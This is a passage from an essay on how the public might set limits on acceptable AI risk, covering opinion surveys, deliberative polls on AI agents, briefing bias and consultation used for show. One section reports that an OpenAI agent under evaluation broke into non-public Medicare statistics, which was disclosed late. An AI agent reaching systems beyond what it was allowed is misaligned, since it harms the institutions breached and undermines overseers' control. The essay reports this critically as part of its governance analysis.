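Most surveys ask about AI too generally to help set an acceptability criterion. For example, the Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026) asked Australians whether "the potential benefits of AI outweigh the potential risks to society" or the risks outweigh the benefits. The share who thought the risks were greater rose from 52% in 2024 to 64% in 2026.

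In May 2026, Verasight's *No clear majority of Americans say AI's benefits outweigh its risks* (2026) asked 1,000 Americans whether they agreed that "on balance, the benefits of AI outweigh the risks". 35% agreed, 37% disagreed and 27% did neither. Lowy didn't offer a neutral answer, which could explain part of the difference. But even without the neutral group, only about 51% of the Americans disagreed, so opinion in the two countries may really differ. Neither survey's question distinguishes people worried about jobs from people worried about extinction.

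More specific questions can also be hard to interpret. In a poll of 3,008 registered American voters, 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Perhaps they don't care, as the title suggests. They may also think their vote can't change anything, or have given a quick answer to a question they had never considered. A developer therefore can't take this low ranking as consent to the risk.

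An Australian survey of 933 people came closer to asking how much risk is acceptable. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports these results:

- 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation.
- 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support even a 50-year delay.
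- Half would not accept a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer.

It's hard to get a single criterion from these answers. If 94% wanted aviation-level safety and only 50% refused the 1% risk, at least 44% wanted aviation-level safety but didn't refuse the 1% risk. Noetel puts the risk of death on a commercial flight at 1 in 30 million, and 1% is 300,000 times as high. People who gave both answers weren't necessarily confused, since they might accept a large risk for an enormous benefit and still expect an ordinary chatbot to be as safe as a plane. But a strict regulator and a lenient developer could each cite one of these answers in support of their position.

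The "4,000 times" in Noetel's title compares recorded aviation deaths with forecasts of AI catastrophes that haven't happened. With about 150 aviation deaths a year, that ratio implies around 600,000 expected deaths a year from AI. If the forecasts were 100 times too high, AI would still be 40 times as dangerous as flying. The conclusion therefore doesn't depend on the forecasts being accurate, only on their being better than guesses, which nobody can confirm yet.

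The survey also suggests that many Australians would not want a company to settle these questions alone. Only 23% trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe. Nine in ten said that safeguards such as mandatory testing and independent audits would increase their trust.

### Asking people who have had time to think

In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a representative group, give the members balanced information, let them discuss it, and then survey them again. According to *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025), the aim is to find out what the public would think if it had a better opportunity to consider the issue.

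In November 2025 the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a deliberative poll on AI agents with 503 people from nationally representative samples of the United States and India. Cohere, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash took part as industry partners. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not listed as partners.

According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants received briefing materials that academics and non-profits had vetted for balance and accuracy. They met in small groups on an online platform that used AI to assist the discussion, and they put questions to experts, some of whom had also vetted the materials.

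Participants in Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* liked agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They became more open to these riskier uses with safeguards, such as having to approve an action before the agent completes it. They also wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. People in both countries wanted agents to ask about their cultural preferences rather than guess from their location or language.

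The sample was large enough to show broad preferences but not small differences between countries. If about 250 people took part in each country, the margin of error for each would be roughly 6 percentage points.

Participants came close to stating an acceptability criterion when they said that an agent may move a user's money if the user has to approve the payment first. A developer could put this criterion in a safety case and then show that the approval step works. But if agents made a million payments a day and the step failed once in 100,000, ten people a day would lose money without approving the payment. The findings that Stanford and Meta highlight don't include a failure rate that people would tolerate, so a developer would still have to choose one. A second round could ask participants directly about this example.

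Neither organisation names a product or policy that a company changed because of the forum. Cohere's chief AI officer, Joelle Pineau, said the results underscored the importance of the company's existing focus on security, privacy and safeguards. A result that supports what a company already does can't show whether the company would have acted on an unwelcome one. Stanford planned another forum for 2026, with more companies and a wider range of subjects.

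Other panels have dealt with subjects further from frontier safety. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes an assembly in French-speaking Switzerland in which 40 citizens, recruited from 7,000 randomly selected addresses, produced 20 proposals. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* covers a poll on a Colorado law about decision-making algorithms, not generative AI.

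No lay panel appears to have reviewed a safety case for a frontier AI system. One obstacle is that companies publish few of them. But DeepMind has published one, and a panel of 40 people could have considered what "severe harm" should mean in it even if they could not read the test results.

### Can the briefing decide the result?

People who are new to a subject depend heavily on whoever explains it to them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an attempt to measure this by surveying the audience at a Harvard book talk before and after the event. The survey examined how people's views of the risk shifted and whether the shift depended on how well they already knew the subject. Because the audience chose to attend, the results can't show how a random sample would react. But if a panel's views moved a long way after a single talk, the criterion it set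 could mostly reflect who gave the talk.

People should change their minds when they learn something relevant, so a large shift in opinion isn't proof of manipulation. But it is hard to tell whether people were informed or manipulated. Stanford had outsiders check its briefing, which helps, though one of them, the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), had also joined the forum as a partner, according to CIP's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input*. In the poll on the Colorado law, Stanford also compared participants with control groups. This can separate the effect of deliberation from the effect of news events, but it can't show whether the briefing was fair or slanted.

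Organisers could measure how much a briefing's slant influences the panel by splitting the panel at random. Half would get a briefing written by the developer, and the other half would get one written by its critics. If the two halves chose similar limits after hearing from both sides, the briefing probably had little influence. The panel would need to be large, because with 20 people in each half, a difference of up to about 31 percentage points on a yes-or-no question could easily be chance. With 250 in each half, that figure would fall to about 9 points.

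Experts are not immune to this either, and the wording of Anthropic's staff survey may have steered the people who answered it.

The choice of questions may influence a panel more than the briefing does. Critics of polling object that it makes people answer questions someone else has framed, and a deliberative poll still offers participants a limited set of options. The two guiding questions Meta lists for the 2025 forum are how people should use AI agents and where users see the most value in them. A participant who thought companies shouldn't build some agents at all would have had trouble saying so in answer to either. Assemblies such as the Swiss one, which ended with proposals from the citizens, leave more room for answers the organisers didn't expect.

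### Risks that cross borders

No panel of practical size can include everyone a frontier model might harm. A random sample of 1,000 people from the whole world would include about 175 Indians and three Australians.

Holding a separate panel in each country wouldn't fully solve this. Suppose three countries each set a limit on the yearly chance of a catastrophe that would affect them all. One chooses 1 in 10,000, another 1 in a million, and the third 1 in 10 million. If a model that exceeds the strictest limit is released, people in the country that set that limit bear more risk than they agreed to. If the strictest limit applies everywhere, one country can keep the model from all the others. Governments would have to negotiate, although the panels would at least show them how much their citizens disagree.

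In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore proposes a three-stage consultation. AI companies would first use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want AI to do and what they want it never to do. Smaller groups would then discuss the answers online, with AI systems as facilitators. Finally, national citizens' assemblies would send their conclusions to a global assembly, which could confirm or replace the earlier answers.

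A consultation through chatbots misses people who don't use them, though AI can harm those people too. Landemore accepts that the first stage would have limited legitimacy. She also cites an investigation by The Economist which found that AI models often hold more extreme values than the average person in the countries surveyed, so they might distort the answers they summarise. She replies that early democratic constitutions excluded women, and later generations corrected them. This is a good argument for starting with an imperfect process when people can revise the result, but it's weaker for a limit on catastrophic risk, since the people left out might not get a chance to correct a mistake.

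### Australia asks afterwards

On 18 June 2026, while OpenAI was evaluating an unreleased model, one of its agents got into non-public statistics held by Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* reports that the company learnt of the breach in August and told the government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened, by writing to a publicly available e-mail address.

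Australians' elected representatives questioned OpenAI on 6 October at a hearing of a parliamentary committee on AI. Sam Altman declined to appear. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised and said the company should have told the government sooner. He agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI hadn't sent the e-mail, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

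OpenAI said the agent had not accessed any personal health records. Nobody died, and the damage was far less than the hundreds of billions of dollars in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The committee's chair, Jo Briskey, still called the incident "utterly unacceptable". It mattered to Australians that a foreign company's software had broken into a public institution they trust, but a safety case limited to OpenAI's definition could have left this out and still been entirely correct.

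The delay was also a failure on a question that needs no technical skill, since almost any panel of Australians could have told OpenAI beforehand that they would want to know at once. Asked why the company hadn't gone straight to ministers, Kwon said staff had been "thinking about this as a technical situation" and had wanted to contact their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*.

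The hearing put OpenAI's explanations and promises on the public record. Kwon said the company would now notify people even when it had only partial information, and would support mandatory reporting of incidents. Not all of this resulted from the hearing, since OpenAI had already alerted New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours the week before. But Parliament can make such promises legally binding, and a panel convened by a company can't.

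After the incident, committee members could ask why an agent under evaluation had been able to reach Medicare's website, but they had no part in deciding, before the evaluation began, whether OpenAI's precautions were good enough.

### Consultation without power

The most common complaint about public consultation is that companies use it for show. Landemore favors consultation more strongly than most, but her own examples partly support this complaint.

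In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for an AI model. Anthropic then trained a model on those principles, and in some areas its outputs were less biased than the standard version's. But a small internal team wrote the new constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, with input from Claude and a few outside experts but not from the public.

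OpenAI's programme from the same year funded ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to develop ways of asking the public about AI. Landemore, who advised the programme, writes that it fell far short of what the company's reach made possible.

In 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 Claude users how they used AI and what they hoped to use it for. The answers are useful to Anthropic as market research, but these questions don't measure how much danger people will accept, and the interviews left out everyone who doesn't use Claude.

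A consultation that can't change a company's decisions can be worse than none if the company treats it as approval. Suppose Larch asks 500 people whether they want Fern to filter dangerous requests, and 90% say yes. Larch could truthfully announce that the public supports its approach to safety, even though nobody had asked people whether they would accept ten more successful attempts a year to make poison gas.

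One safeguard is to have the panel set the limit before anyone knows the test results. If Larch runs its trial first, measures a difference of 5 points and then asks whether 5 is acceptable, people will feel pressure to say yes, and Larch can reword the question if they don't. If a panel has already chosen a limit of 2 points, Larch has to either improve Fern or explain publicly why it is overruling the panel, in which case it can't claim that the public agreed.

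Landemore wants governments to give assemblies official standing and public money, and to commit to acting on their decisions. She also asks Anthropic to open the next revision of Claude's constitution to the public, which the company could do without waiting for a law.
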